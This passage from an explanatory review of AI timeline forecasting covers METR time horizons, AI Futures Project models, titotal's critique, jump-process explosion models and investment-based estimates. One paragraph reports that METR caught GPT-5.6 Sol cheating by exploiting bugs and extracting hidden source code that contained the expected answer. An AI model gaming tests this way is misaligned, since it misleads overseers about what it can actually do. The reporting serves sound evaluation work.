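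Errors in the task lengths matter about as much. METR estimates that 80% of single human times are within a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The longest recorded lengths are probably too long, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, and this inflates the horizons of the best models. A rough correction lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes on METR's usual curve. Three other curves, including the Weibull, gave between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes, so the choice of curve mattered less after the correction. METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain.

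Nguyen and Fithian question the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They replaced that linear relationship with a flexible curve shared by all AI models and found that difficulty hardly changes across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than the shared-slope logistic curve did, mainly for AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. They also estimated each model's general ability without converting it to time. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to the logistic horizons, so those horizons may work better as an ability score than as a literal length of time.

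How METR scores cheating can change the horizon far more than any of this. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. If METR counts attempts with cheating as failures, which is its usual rule, the 50% horizon is 11.3 hours. If it discards them, the horizon is 71 hours, and if it counts them as successes, it is over 270 hours. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to about a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

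How to treat attempts in which the model cheated depends on what the forecaster wants to know. Counting them as failures suits a forecast of useful work, because a stolen answer is no use to someone who needs working software, but it may understate what the model could have done without cheating. Discarding them avoids having to score them, but leaves METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

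### Completing a task and reaching a milestone

The GPT-5.6 Sol results also show how the chance of completing a task differs from the chance that AI has reached a milestone, in this case a 50% horizon of at least 24 hours. The table assumes a slope of 0.6 and treats METR's intervals as bell curves on a logarithmic scale, with a different width on each side of the estimate.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon (95% interval) | Chance of completing a 24-hour task | Chance that the milestone has been reached |
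|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | 39% | 12% |
| Discarded | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | 66% | 89% |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Over 81% | No interval given |

The third column is a frequency over many tasks, and the fourth is a degree of belief about the model's true horizon. If METR added enough tasks to establish that the horizon was exactly 11.3 hours, the chance of completing a 24-hour task would still be 39%, but the chance that GPT-5.6 Sol had reached the milestone would fall to zero.

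The time horizon required for the Automated Coder is unknown, so forecasters who extrapolate horizons need a probability distribution over possible thresholds. They also need to judge how far success on METR's tasks carries over to the job. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate jobs. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can check the results, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

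Data from real work suggest that the difference is large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 23% in March, and 35% of its four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. A logistic curve through the two October figures has a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. This calculation is rough because it uses only two broad categories, but the 50% horizon is far below the lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's suite.

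In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data of this kind to argue that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in practice. Part of the gap may come from METR timing people who are new to a project. They take longer than a company's own researchers would, so the same task can count as longer on METR's scale. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

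METR's November 2026 revision, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers more work of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the revision adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

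Success on real work also varies widely between kinds of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve its models to users. If agents became perfect at monitoring, the average would rise, but people would still have to write most of the serving code.

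## From a time horizon to full automation of coding: the AI Futures models

A forecaster who thinks METR's tasks are easier than real work can still extrapolate METR's trend, and allow for the difference by requiring a very long horizon. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) does this for AI 2027, a widely read scenario from AI Futures Project in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Its milestone is the superhuman coder, an AI system that a company can use to run 30 times as many coding agents as it has human research engineers, on 5% of its compute, with each agent working 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

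Eli Lifland thought an AI could automate large coding projects if it completed 80% of the real projects that take the best engineers six months. He raised the requirement to ten years for METR's suite, because its tasks have clearer feedback than real projects and METR times people who don't know the code. His 80% interval (10th to 90th percentile) runs from one month to 1,200 years. Nikola Jurkovic put the requirement at a month and a half, with an interval from 16 to 4,000 hours. He pointed out that the people METR timed had a horizon of only about 90 minutes. Both forecasters count working time, so a year is 2,000 hours.

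These are threshold distributions F(x), with a normal curve on the logarithm of the horizon. To turn them into dates, the forecasters simulate many futures. Each run starts from 15 minutes, the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and draws a required horizon, a doubling time and a growth curve at random. The median doubling time is 4.5 months, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9. The program finds when the horizon reaches the requirement, adds about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better models than they release. Progress within a run also speeds up as AI begins to help with research. The arrival dates from all the runs form the forecast. Lifland's runs had a median of August 2027 and an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039.

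### Constant and shrinking doubling times

Lifland gave a 45% chance to a constant doubling time, 45% to doublings that each take 10% less time than the last, and 10% to doublings that each take 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%, respectively. Growth with shrinking doubling times is called superexponential because it eventually outpaces any exponential curve.

If the first doubling takes T₀ months, n doublings take n × T₀ months at a constant rate. If each takes 10% less time than the last, they take

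T₀ × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1.

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ falls towards zero, so the total never exceeds ten times T₀. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The table shows how long the horizon takes to grow from 15 minutes to various requirements, before the other adjustments.

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Months, constant doubling time | Months, each doubling 10% shorter |
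|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 6 | 27 | 21 |
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic's median) | 9.9 | 45 | 29 |
| 10 years (Lifland's median) | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| 1,200 years | 23.2 | 104 | 41 |
| Infinite | No finite number | Never | 45 |

Lifland's median requirement is about 80 times Jurkovic's. This difference delays the milestone by 28 months on the exponential curve but by only 8 months on the superexponential one. Raising the requirement to 1,200 years adds only four more months on the superexponential curve.

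The choice of curve also has a large effect on the probabilities. Suppose the first doubling takes exactly 4.5 months from March 2025. By March 2028, the horizon is 64 hours on the exponential curve and about five working years on the superexponential one. With Lifland's distribution, the chance that the horizon has passed the requirement by then is 6% on the exponential curve and 43% on the superexponential one. With Jurkovic's distribution, the chances are 26% and 96%.

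Research speed-ups matter about as much. In the simulations, a superhuman coder makes algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast at Lifland's median estimate. Earlier AI models provide part of that gain, so even the "exponential" runs accelerate in calendar time. With every input at its median, the model dates a superhuman coder to January 2027 with superexponential growth and September 2028 with exponential growth, according to AI Futures Project. Without the research speed-ups, the same inputs would give roughly mid-2028 and mid-2031.

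Some of that acceleration came from a programming error. Halfway to a superhuman coder, AI was supposed to make research 1.87 times as fast in a typical run, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. In a correction added in December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the error had moved the median by about nine months.

### Adding up the gaps

Lifland put more weight on a second method, which models the differences between METR's tasks and real work separately instead of raising the required horizon. It starts when AI matches the best human experts on RE-Bench, the machine learning benchmark. AI then has to reach an 80% horizon of about a month, which Lifland expected to take 18 months at the 2024 pace of progress. He then added estimates for the remaining gaps.

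| Remaining gap | Lifland's median, in months at the 2024 pace |
|---|---|
| Working in large codebases | 3 |
| Working without tests or detailed instructions | 6 |
| Handling several connected projects | 1.4 |
| Specialising in a company's own work | 1.7 |
| Becoming 30 times cheaper and faster | 6.9 |
| Anything else | 5.5 |

This method gave Lifland a median of December 2028. Professional forecasters at FutureSearch used it with their own estimates and got 2032. Most of their gaps were longer, including 18 months for working without feedback, because they doubted that skills learned on tasks with automatic scoring would transfer to work with vague and changing goals. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* gives their reasons for expecting a later date, including that a team of agents has to decide which approach to try, divide the work and combine the results.

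Listing the gaps makes disagreements easier to find, but the estimates are no easier to check because existing benchmarks don't measure most of the gaps. Lifland's overall median, which also allowed for factors outside both models, was 2030.

### Why the horizon might become infinite

A one-week horizon can naturally be read to mean that a company should give AI the tasks that take less than a week and people the longer ones. If AI eventually outperforms people at tasks of every length, the horizon on this reading is infinite, because there is no length above which a company should prefer a person. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so AI Futures Project prefers a superexponential one.

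METR's horizon, however, depends on how often AI succeeds, whether or not people would do better. As Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged in 2025, an AI that beats people at everything could still fail more often on longer tasks, as people do, and its measured horizon would then stay finite. The argument also leaves the timing open, since it is compatible with decades of exponential growth followed by a sudden change. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of AI 2027, has noted that the final rise could be a jump at an unknown date.

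Lifland and Jurkovic also argued that long tasks differ less from one another than short ones do. Someone who can manage a one-month project probably has most of the skills needed for a two-month project, whereas going from one day to two may require new planning skills. On their curve, the doubling from one month to two takes about a third less time than the doubling from one day to two. The argument seems plausible for people, but Lifland and Jurkovic were unsure whether it applies to AI, which has so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

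Their only data came from METR's finding that the horizon doubled every three and a half months in 2024 and early 2025, compared with every seven months since 2019. That is weak support for a superexponential curve, because a one-time switch to faster exponential growth would look the same. If AI was already speeding up research, as the model assumes, that could also explain some of the change. Kokotajlo leaned against the superexponential reading in December 2025 because other benchmarks had also sped up, although nobody expects those to grow superexponentially, and because companies had just begun to spend heavily on training models by rewarding them for completing tasks. He expected that spending to grow more slowly once it made up most of the cost of training.

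### titotal's critique and Lifland's reply

In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a detailed attack on the model. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, derived the formula for the superexponential curve, which Lifland and Jurkovic had described only in words:

horizon after t months = 15 minutes / (1 − t/45)^6.58.

The denominator reaches zero at 45 months. Neither the starting horizon nor the required one affects that date, so an AI that could handle only nanosecond-long tasks would still become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds in the full simulation, the most likely date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The forecasters also used the same 10% reduction in every superexponential run, even though it determines when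 the horizon becomes infinite.

titotal then fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. One was the superexponential curve, with each doubling about 8% shorter than the last. The other also bends upwards but never becomes infinite. They fit the 11 data points almost equally well. By 2030, the horizon is infinite on one and a few months on the other.

To show how little the data constrain the forecast, titotal drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story, but endorsed none of them.

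| Growth of the 80% horizon | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Recent fast growth, each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve with research speed-ups | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| titotal's gentler upward curve | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Exponential at METR's long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
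| Logistic, levelling off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

Later data are evidence against the two fastest curves. In spring 2026, METR measured an 80% horizon of about three hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, when those curves were within months of reaching a horizon of a month and a half. The measurement is compatible with the other four curves, including the one that levels off at ten hours.

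titotal found problems with the research speed-ups as well. Run backwards, the formula implied that AI progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic thought AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. In the second method, the write-up fitted a logistic curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulations used dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgement. AI Futures Project had also circulated a graph of its "superexponential prediction" that the model had not produced, and Lifland agreed that it was unrepresentative.

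Replying for himself and Kokotajlo, Lifland accepted several of the criticisms and awarded titotal a $500 bounty. He dropped an argument about the shortening delay between training and releasing a model, because titotal had shown that it pointed towards slower growth. But he maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. He thought a model that included every important factor would have to rely on judgement, because the data to validate all its parts did not exist. He agreed that the choice of superexponential curve was fairly arbitrary, but found titotal's gentler alternative less plausible.

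He answered the nanosecond example by saying that a forecaster who lowers the starting horizon should also lower the probability of superexponential growth. The case for such growth is stronger at long horizons, since going from 100 years to 1,000 seems much easier than going from one day to ten. This is reasonable, but it means the present horizon affects the superexponential runs mainly through the forecaster's choice of curve. Readers may therefore think METR's measurements constrain the date more than they do.

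Lifland's revised model gave the superexponential curve a 25% chance of applying from the start and let it begin at longer horizons in most other runs. This change moved the median five months later, and accounting for the growing difficulty of software research added another 13 months, moving it from August 2027 to February 2029 in total. Lifland's two revised models still gave a roughly 25% to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. He put that chance above 10% even for someone certain that the horizon would not grow superexponentially by itself.

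### The December 2025 model

In AI Futures Project's next model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, which grows with a company's hardware, staff and use of AI in research. The horizon required for the milestone then determines how much effective compute is needed, which Cotra had estimated from the brain. The main milestone also changed to the Automated Coder, which has to replace a company's whole coding staff but doesn't need to match the superhuman coder's speed or number of copies.

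AI Futures Project also used the new model to forecast when the superhuman coder will arrive. With Lifland's median inputs, the forecast is December 2031, five years later than in the old model with superexponential growth.

| Reason for the later date | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller research speed-ups before full automation of coding | 2 years |
| Updated inputs, mostly for the growth of the horizon | 1 year |
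| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Counting the compute that experiments need | 1 year |

The forecasters pushed the date back mainly because they had corrected and extended their model. Slower growth than expected in 80% horizons accounted for only about seven months of the delay. Someone who saw only the dates might have thought that AI progress had fallen years behind schedule.

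The simulations gave Lifland a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. He moved his own forecast to mid-2032 to allow for undiscovered mistakes and possible shortages of training data. He gave a 10% chance to a date before mid-2027 and a 10% chance to a date after 2085.

Using his own inputs, Kokotajlo found that switching from superexponential to exponential growth in the time horizon delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. In the 2025 model, the same switch had delayed the superhuman coder by only 20 months, probably because that model's stronger research speed-ups shortened every path. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, as it had recently, exponential growth would give 2030.

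He doubted that he should hold the required horizon fixed in this test. If even an AI that outperforms people at every task has a finite horizon, then a ten-year horizon means something different than it does on a curve that goes to infinity. A forecaster who switches curves may therefore also have to change the distribution for the required horizon. The simulations treat the growth curve and the required horizon as separate inputs, which makes it harder to estimate how much the curve alone matters.

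### Coding uplift and revenue

In 2026, AI Futures Project's forecasters cut the required horizon from three years to one. This removes about 1.6 doublings, which brings the milestone forward by just over six months if the doubling time is a constant four months. The effect is smaller on a superexponential curve because the removed doublings are short.

A later 2026 update from AI Futures Project added coding uplift and revenue to time horizon as indices, and gave uplift the most weight. The forecasters were unsure which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and they knew that people strongly disagreed about the growth curve.

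Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so the forecasters extrapolate the uplift minus 1. If that quantity doubles every D months, the time left is

D × log₂[(U* − 1)/(U − 1)],

where U is today's uplift and U* is the uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a requirement of 20. The quantity has to grow 19-fold, which is about 4.2 doublings or 21 months and puts the milestone around mid-2028. The table changes one of his inputs at a time.

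| Input changed | Months to an Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Required uplift of 32 | 25 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 |
| Uplift today of 1.2 | 33 |
| Uplift today of 1.04 | 44 |

The required uplift matters much less here than the required horizon does on an exponential curve. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, adds less than one doubling, whereas Lifland's original interval for the required horizon covers about 14 doublings.

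Today's uplift has a much larger effect, and nobody has measured it well. A METR study estimated it at between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4. Anthropic's surveys suggest that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which means that uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. Staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, but Kokotajlo argues that this wouldn't affect the doubling time unless the bias were growing. He lengthens the doubling time to about three and a half months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the figure of 4, was ahead of the long-run trend. He then settles on five months, partly out of deference to other researchers.

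The two survey results are not directly comparable, because the 1.25 is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the 4 is a geometric mean. A few very large reported gains can pull a geometric mean above the median, so some of the apparent growth may come from the change of measure.

One reader of the update questioned whether a speed-up can show that people are no longer needed. If AI makes engineers 20 times as fast but produces nothing without them, a company that fires them gets no code. The full model handles this by assuming that the share of coding tasks AI can do follows a logistic curve whose ceiling is above 100%, so AI eventually does every task. Kwa's model sets the ceiling at exactly 100%, so some work always remains for people. Today's uplift can't show which ceiling is right, because the two curves are nearly the same until almost all the work is automated.

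For the revenue method, the forecasters estimate what the leading AI developer would earn when it first has an Automated Coder. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, but they expect slower growth from now on and use a median of fivefold to sevenfold a year. Revenue is easier to measure than uplift, but it is less closely tied to the milestone because it also depends on prices and on how much computing power companies devote to customers.

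All three indices gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than three separate forecasts would be, because each index determines only how much effective compute the milestone requires, and the same model then projects when companies will reach it. If that projection is too fast, all three dates are too early. The forecasters also acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift formula before he chose his own inputs.

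Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast with this update, got a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. If the milestone has not arrived by the start of 2030, his adjusted forecast gives it a 50% chance in the following five years, down from about 67%. All these forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, so they leave out any delay from regulation or companies choosing to slow down.

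### Grading AI 2027

AI Futures Project also grades the AI 2027 scenario against events. In 2026, it estimated that AI was progressing at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. The scenario's description of early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", was largely accurate. Its estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind was also close to the gap on the ECI, which was about seven months. But the scenario had China merging its leading AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, which had not happened. Public attention to AI had also grown much less than predicted on the survey that the forecasters had chosen to measure it.

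The forecasters get a new date by stretching the scenario's schedule. In the scenario, full automation of coding arrives at the start of 2027, 21 months after April 2025. At 75% of that pace, it would take 28 months and arrive in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028, closer to the dates from the three indices.

This grading tests how fast the indices have moved along one path. It doesn't test the threshold distribution, because no company has yet reached the milestone and shown what horizon or uplift it needed. It also doesn't test the probabilities in the 2025 forecast, which covered many paths besides the scenario's. Stretching the schedule assumes that the rest of the scenario will run late by the same proportion. But its last stages depend on research speed-ups, which are well behind the other measures, partly because the forecasters have since lowered their estimate of how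 much AI was helping when the scenario began. If the speed-ups stay behind, the remaining stages will take longer than the average pace suggests.

The data so far can't settle the argument over superexponential growth either. After one year, the 2025 model's median curves, without research speed-ups, give 80% horizons of 1.6 hours for exponential growth and 1.9 hours for superexponential growth. METR's measurement of about three hours for the early Mythos Preview is above both, and the difference between the curves is smaller than the effect of METR's modelling choices. After two years, in March 2027, the curves give 10 and 38 hours, a gap large enough to measure. But Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would have almost stopped measuring horizons by 2027, because building longer tasks and timing people on them costs so much.

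## Models in which progress comes in random jumps

AI Futures Project's simulations draw their inputs at random, and each run then follows a smooth path. Li and colleagues make the path itself random. In their model, capability stays flat between sudden jumps. Even a forecaster who knew the milestone's threshold and the average rate of progress could only assign probabilities to dates, because the date depends on when the next jump comes.

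### The jump process

The model has a single index, capability A, and two rules. While capability is A, the next improvement arrives at the rate κA^ε per month. When it arrives, it multiplies A by 1 + h. The rate is a hazard, so the chance of an improvement within t months is

1 − e^(−κA^ε × t).

The exponent ε sets the strength of the feedback from AI to AI research. When ε is positive, each improvement shortens the expected wait for the next one, because better AI does more of the research; at zero, improvements arrive at a constant rate. Li and colleagues use ε = 0.39, which they derive from two central estimates in a University of Cambridge working paper on automating AI research. They take the estimate for the returns to extra research labour (1.40) and subtract the estimate for how quickly new ideas become harder to find (1.01).

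They also assume that the logarithm of capability initially grows by an average of 0.154 a month, which corresponds to a doubling every 4.5 months. Each jump adds ln(1 + h) to that logarithm. A tenfold jump (h = 9) adds 2.30, so tenfold jumps must arrive at a rate of 0.154/2.30, or 0.067 a month, to produce the assumed growth. Over 12 months, this rate adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.80, so the chance of a jump is 1 − e^(−0.80), or 55%.

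After that jump, A is ten times as high and the rate is 2.45 (10^0.39) times as high. The new rate is 0.164 a month, or 1.97 over the next 12 months, so the chance of another tenfold jump in that time is about 86%.

If the first year passes without a jump, the chance for the second year is still 55%, because the rate depends only on capability, which has not changed. Failures lower the chance in Davidson's model but not in this one, because Li and colleagues treat κ as known. A forecaster unsure of κ would lower the estimate after a year without a jump.

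Forecasting a milestone requires combining the process with a threshold distribution. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the milestone requires at most ten times today's capability, with the other 50% spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10 and 100 times. If each jump is tenfold, one jump is enough for thresholds up to 10 times, and two are enough for the rest. The chance of at least one jump within 12 months is 55%, and the chance of at least two is 34%, so the chance of reaching the milestone within the year is the average of the two, about 45%. Smooth growth with the same ε and starting pace would multiply capability by 26 over the year, raising the chance to 71%.

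Jumps can also make milestones arrive together. If one milestone requires three times today's capability and another requires eight times, a single tenfold jump reaches both, so forecasters can't use the easier one as an early warning of the harder one.

### How the jump size changes the odds

Nobody has measured h, and Li and colleagues describe it as a free parameter with no direct empirical counterpart. What counts as one improvement is partly a matter of definition. For example, a company that combines twenty small advances in one new model produces a jump in any index of released models, even if its researchers progressed steadily.

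The table shows how h affects the chance that capability rises at least tenfold. Every row starts with the same average growth of 0.154 a month in the logarithm of capability.

| Each jump multiplies capability by | Jumps per year at the opening rate | Tenfold rise within 3 months | Tenfold rise within 12 months | Another tenfold rise in the 12 months after the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 186 | Almost 0% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
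| 1.1 | 19 | Under 0.1% | 80% | Over 99% |
| 2 | 2.7 | 2% | 54% | 99% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 18% | 55% | 86% |

With 1% improvements, the random waits between improvements average out, and capability rises tenfold after about ten months in nearly every run. With tenfold jumps, a tenfold rise is far more likely within the first three months but much less likely within the full year. The figures for doublings are slightly low because three doublings give only an eightfold rise, so reaching tenfold takes a fourth, which brings the rise to sixteenfold.

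The results also depend on what "the same average growth" means. A forecaster could keep the average growth of capability itself at 15.4% a month, instead of the average growth of its logarithm. A tenfold jump adds 900% at once, so 0.154/9, or 0.017, jumps a month would be enough. The chance of a tenfold jump in the first year then falls from 55% to 19%, and the chance of another within a year of that jump falls from 86% to 40%. Li and colleagues use the growth of the logarithm for their numbers, as do forecasters who draw a straight line through an index on a logarithmic scale.

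### The spread of the explosion date

If ε is positive, the waits shrink so quickly that infinitely many improvements fit into a finite time. With tenfold jumps, the expected waits are 14.9 months, then 6.1, then 2.5, and so on, for a total of 25.2 months. Li and colleagues call the moment when capability becomes infinite the explosion time. In their model, an explosion is certain if ε is positive and impossible otherwise, whatever the size of the jumps, so randomness affects only the date.

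| Size of each improvement | Mean explosion date, in months | 5th to 95th percentile | Chance of explosion within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | Almost 0% |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| 100% (doubling) | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
| 900% (tenfold) | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

With smooth growth, the explosion always comes at 16.65 months. Larger jumps delay it on average but make a very early explosion more likely, so a forecaster who looked only at the mean would underestimate the risk in the first year.

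The forecast doesn't become more precise relative to the time left as the explosion approaches. When each improvement is a doubling, the standard deviation of the time left is always 37% of its expected value. The forecast date moves earlier at each improvement and later during each wait. The uncertainty is greater if the improvements vary in size, with many small ones and a few huge ones. In one such case that Li and colleagues solve exactly, the 37% rises to 49% for the same expected time left.

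Suppose a safety measure takes 12 months to put in place and must have a 95% chance of being ready before the explosion. If progress comes in doublings, work on the measure has to start while the expected wait for the next doubling is at least 5.6 months. In the model, that wait is only 4.5 months at the start, so even work begun then would be too late to meet the 95% requirement.

Uncertainty about ε has a larger effect than the random timing. The Cambridge paper cites an estimate with a 90% interval of 0.727 to 2.094 for the ratio of the two quantities behind ε, and an explosion requires a ratio above 1. Li and colleagues turn this interval into an illustrative distribution, which gives a 26% chance that no explosion ever happens. If one happens, the median wait under smooth growth is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance that it takes more than five years and a 7% chance that it takes more than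 ten. The mean wait is infinite because values of ε barely above zero produce extremely long waits.

Infinite capability is impossible, and Li and colleagues describe the explosion as a property of an idealised power law. They show that any fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it in research prevents an explosion in their delayed version of the model. With a three-month delay, smooth growth still accelerates, and the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. In a July 2026 report summarised in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, Phil Trammell gives another reason to doubt that ε stays constant. He argues that even with millions of virtual researchers, the difficulty of dividing, coordinating and recombining their work could limit progress.

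These objections weaken the explosion date more than a forecast for a nearby milestone, which requires the power law to hold only up to the threshold. Li and colleagues present their numbers as illustrations of their theorems, not as forecasts of either kind. They also write that recent signs of faster AI research do not establish that the feedback is strong enough for an explosion.

### Telling acceleration from steady growth

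Li and colleagues use the same model to work out how soon an observer could tell that progress was accelerating. The observer records a fixed number of waits between improvements, then decides whether improvements arrive at a constant rate or at a rate that rises by a factor of (1 + h)^ε after each one. The observer knows the starting rate and exactly how large the acceleration would be.

To keep the chance of either mistake at 5%, the observer needs approximately

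n = (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

improvements. Here ℓ = ε × ln(1 + h) is the amount that each improvement adds to the logarithm of the rate, and z is 1.645, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds 5% of the time. For improvements of 10%, ℓ is 0.037 and the formula gives about 29. The exact answer is 30.

The first few waits do little to distinguish the two hypotheses, which predict nearly the same rate for them. After k improvements, the predicted logarithms of the rate differ by kℓ, and the evidence from each wait grows roughly with the square of that difference. The total evidence therefore grows roughly as ℓ² times the cube of the number of improvements. This is why making ℓ eight times smaller multiplies the number of improvements required by only four.

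| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Expected time of the decision | Expected time left before explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100% (doubling) | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 900% (tenfold) | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

When progress comes in smaller improvements, an observer needs to see more of them to be reasonably sure that progress is accelerating. But they arrive so much faster that the observer still has more time left before the explosion. If progress comes in doublings, the observer can expect to have less than two months left.

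Detecting an acceleration is harder in practice because observers don't know the starting rate. Li and colleagues think this raises the number of improvements required by about 60%, but they haven't proved it. The acceleration may also begin at an unknown date rather than at the start of the record. And someone who repeats the test after every improvement has more than a 5% chance of a false alarm, because the 5% figure assumes the test is run only once.

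Counting improvements is even harder. Li and colleagues give the example of the 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, which formed 372 groups of related results. Three were withdrawn a day later because of a sign error. A monitor could count 722 improvements, 372 or far fewer, depending on how many results turn out to be both correct and useful for further research.

### Jump probabilities in economic models

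Li and colleagues use capability, average growth and jump size to calculate the chance of a jump. In some economic models, that chance is instead an input used to calculate effects on share prices or economic growth.

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) gives an AI singularity the same probability, p, every year. Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, wrote the preface and the specification, and AI agents generated nearly all the rest, including the mathematics. In the main example, a singularity raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household's consumption falls by a quarter. The household can't buy shares in the private AI companies whose owners gain, so it pays extra for publicly traded AI stocks, which do well in a singularity and offset part of the loss.

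Chen tries values of p from 0.1% to 1% and doesn't estimate any of them. The table shows prices as multiples of yearly dividends, assuming that a singularity carries no risk of human extinction.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI stocks | Other stocks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |

The yearly chance of a singularity, p, can't be inferred from the prices of AI stocks alone, because prices in the model also depend on how much a singularity would harm investors. If the household's consumption fell by 40% instead of 25%, a p of a little under 0.4% would produce about the same prices as a p of 1% does in the table. Extinction risk instead lowers prices, because shares are worthless to investors if they don't survive. With a 20% chance that a singularity causes extinction, a p of 1% gives a ratio of 1.7 instead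 of 2.0.

According to the paper's human-written preface, another of its results, on when households would block AI development, is incorrect as stated, and the AI agents assigned to find errors missed it. The price formula is separate from that result and gives the 13.3 in the table. The more important limitation for a forecaster is that p is a fixed yearly hazard, so it does not depend on how fast AI is improving.

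Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use investment data to estimate the size of a jump. Their jumps, which they call booms, are sudden rises in the AI sector's productivity. They add up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which was $155 billion in 2022 and totals $2,452 billion for 2024 to 2027, including forecasts. They then ask how much more productive AI must have become for that spending to break even.

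The calculation is short. AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, so if the 2022 spending only replaced worn-out equipment, the companies had 155/0.25, or $620 billion, of it. In the model, the amount of equipment a company wants rises in proportion to productivity. If productivity rises by a factor of B, the companies replace the first year's losses, expand their stock to B times its old size, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years. Total spending is therefore

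620 × (0.25 + B − 1 + 0.75B).

Setting this equal to 2,452 gives B = 2.69. Wachter and Wachter also calculate B for each company separately and get values from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle.

This method estimates the boom that managers believe has happened. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the managers may be wrong, like the companies that laid too much optical fibre in the late 1990s. Competition may also lead companies to build for market shares that add up to more than the whole market.

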